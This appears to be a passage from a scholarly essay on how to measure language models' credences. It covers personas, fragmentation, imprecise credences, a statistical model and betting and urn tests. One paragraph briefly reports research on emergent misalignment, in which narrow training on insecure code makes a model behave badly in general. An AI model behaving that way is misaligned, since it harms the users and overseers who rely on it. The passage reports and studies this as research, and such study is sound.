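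Answers can also differ between formats when the question isn't about belief. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), Claude Haiku's median answers to an open question about the maximum tax ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year across nine scenarios. In a yes-or-no referendum, it voted for a tax of $3,000 every time, even though the prompt specified a lower income. Agreement bias could explain this difference, and it could make reports of credence differ from choices in the same way.

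### Factors tied to a persona or to earlier reasoning

So far, every prompt has gone to the model in its default role. Suppose the researcher instead asks about the same propositions under two *personas*, or characters that the model adopts. If all loadings are .8, prompts within a persona correlate at .8 × .8 = .64. If prompts in different personas correlate at .60, the two persona factors correlate at .60/.64 = .94, and one credence per proposition is nearly enough. If they correlate at only .25, the factors correlate at .39, and it is unclear whose credence the researcher has measured.

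Several philosophers think that the trained model is the wrong place to look for beliefs anyway. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three candidates for a mind:

- the model as it runs in one conversation;
- the part of a conversation in which one persona is active;
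- the mechanisms that produce a given persona in every conversation.

These candidates predict different correlations. If the third is right, the same persona should have similar credences in separate conversations. If the first is right, a credence could belong to one conversation and stay the same when the persona changes within it. Reasoning already in the context explains about half of the variance among a model's stated probabilities for one case, which gives some support to the view that credences belong to a conversation.

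A credence that varies between conversations could still belong to the trained model. People change their credences when they hear an argument, and we still treat them as the same person. A trained model could likewise have stable *conditional* credences, such as .20 that a patient has kidney disease given one piece of reasoning and .35 given another. Treating the two conversations as separate believers would require differences that the evidence and arguments in the context don't explain.

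Attributing credences to personas raises the further problem of pretense. A model playing a medieval astronomer may state a 95% probability that the Sun circles the Earth and accept every matching bet. Its answers would share a strong factor, but an actor who doesn't believe the lines could produce the same factor. Norby raises a similar difficulty for fragments. To keep a conversation moving, someone may talk as if a man has a gold tooth while knowing that the tooth isn't gold. The speaker accepts the claim without believing it, and acceptance is hard to distinguish from belief on a theory that lets beliefs guide behavior in only some contexts.

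Research on models' internal activity offers one way to distinguish pretended credences from a persona's own. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which playing historical roles convincingly left a model's internal representations of truth largely intact. Those representations changed more broadly under *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model behave badly in general. On this evidence, the astronomer's 95% is probably pretense, whereas the misaligned persona may have some credences of its own. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters could plausibly have minds, against Jonathan Birch's view that users merely project minds onto them.

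An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests a more direct test. They took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to adopt a persona that claims to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the model's internal record of its own earlier turns toward the usual assistant. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with each record. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original record and a language model with the altered one. A researcher could make the same change and then ask for credences. Since the evidence in the conversation would be the same, any change in the credences would have to come from the persona. If the credences didn't change, that would favor attributing them to the conversation or the trained model.

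### No stable factor

A factor is unstable if its loadings change greatly when the researcher uses different propositions or replaces a few prompts. In the extreme case, responses to the prompts barely correlate, as Ghosh and colleagues found with percentages, verbal labels and answer-or-pass decisions. They conclude that verbalized confidence isn't a stable scalar property of these models. The prompts may have been bad at eliciting credences, especially as most of the percentages were near 100, so we can't conclude that the models have none.

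Another part of the study supports the second explanation. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic called resolution. Resolution was .032 for the verbal labels, .052 for classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and .064 for the agreement among ten sampled answers. The agreement among answers therefore contained about twice as much information about correctness as the labels did.

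That information needn't be a credence, though, just as a biased coin can land heads nine times out of ten without being confident of anything. The classifiers aren't independent evidence either, since Ghosh and colleagues trained them to predict whether the sampled answers would agree. In about half of the combinations of model and question type that passed their checks, the classifier from the earliest layer where one worked did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question.

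A control with known probabilities would help separate bad prompts from missing credences. The researcher could describe an urn with 100 balls, 70 of them red, and ask in every format about the proposition that a randomly drawn ball is red. Repeating this with other numbers of red balls would show which formats follow the probability. If the bets don't follow it, the model probably misunderstands them, and the researcher should drop or rewrite that prompt. If every format works for urns but the formats still don't correlate for geography, the absence of a credence becomes a much better explanation. The control only checks that the formats could express a credence if there were one. It doesn't show that the model has credences about urns, because the model could calculate each answer from the prompt.

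### Imprecise credence and spread that differs between propositions

A model could also have a credence in some propositions and nothing so definite in others. Suppose five templates give these answers about two propositions, after correction for each template's intercept and loading:

| | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Precision φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition A | .58, .59, .60, .61, .62 | .60 | .016 | 959 |
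| Proposition B | .30, .45, .60, .75, .90 | .60 | .237 | 3.3 |

The last column is the precision in Smolin and Wilder's beta distribution, which they keep the same for all of a model's cases in a domain. A single φ that matched the average variance here would be about 7.5 and imply a standard deviation of .17 for both propositions, ten times too large for A and too small for B. The remedy is to give each proposition i its own precision:

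answer_ij ~ Beta(m_ij φ_i, (1 − m_ij) φ_i)

ln φ_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here m_ij is the answer the factor model predicts for template j. The second line assumes that the log precisions are normally distributed across propositions, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there are few answers. If τ is zero, every proposition has the same precision. Five answers give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a fifteenfold difference is far too large to be due to chance under this kind of model.

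Biased templates can't explain the difference, because A and B have about the same latent value and a constant bias would spread their answers equally. There are at least three other explanations for B:

- *Error.* The model has a credence of about .6, but something about B, such as an ambiguous phrase, makes its answers noisy.
- *Imprecision.* The model's attitude is itself a range, perhaps from .3 to .9. Philosophers often represent this as a set of probability functions, and Elga and Rayo suggest that each row of an access table could contain such a set.
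- *Indeterminacy.* There is no fact about which credence the model has, because several attributions fit its behavior equally well.

None of these is the same as having several factors. A fragmented model could have a precise credence of .35 when it reports and .85 when it chooses. A one-factor model could fit the answers of a language model with imprecise credences, with the factor giving the center of each range. The width of the range would be a second number for each proposition, but if it only spreads the answers evenly around the center, it adds nothing to the correlations between templates, so an ordinary factor analysis would miss it. Smolin and Wilder's second dimension wouldn't capture it either, because that dimension changes the expected answers and leaves φ the same for every case.

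Repeating each prompt is the easiest further check. If a single template produces answers from .3 to .9 when repeated, much of B's spread is sampling noise. The researcher has to use the same sampling settings for both propositions because, as Keeling and Street point out, restricting a model to its most probable tokens can make its answers look consistent whatever its credence. Rewording B without adding facts should reduce the spread if an ambiguous phrase caused it. Imprecision that comes from limited evidence should remain after the rewording but shrink when the researcher adds relevant facts.

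Offering bets both on and against B provides another check. An agent with a precise credence of .6 that cares only about expected points will bet on B if the break-even probability is below .6, and against B if it is below .4. An agent with a range from .3 to .9 might accept only bets that look good throughout the range, so it would bet on B only below .3 and against B only below .1, and would refuse many bets on both sides. Risk aversion also makes an agent refuse both sides, but it should do so about equally for A and B. Refusing both sides over a wider range of break-even probabilities for B than for A would therefore favor imprecision. An agent that never refuses both sides could still have imprecise credences, because it could follow a less cautious rule.

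Indeterminacy is harder to test. Suppose one template always gives .3 for B and another always gives .9, and each number predicts half of the model's choices about B. An interpretationist could say that neither number is the model's credence, while someone who takes credences to be internal states would want to look inside the model first. If two groups of templates disagreed in this way about many other propositions too, the split would appear as a second factor, and fragmentation would describe the model better than indeterminacy.

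The researcher could also ask the model for a range. An answer of "30% to 90%" is another report with its own bias and noise, so it doesn't establish that the credence is imprecise. But if the model stated wider ranges for the propositions that also have a wide gap between bets and a wide spread across templates, all three measures could serve as indicators of one latent width.
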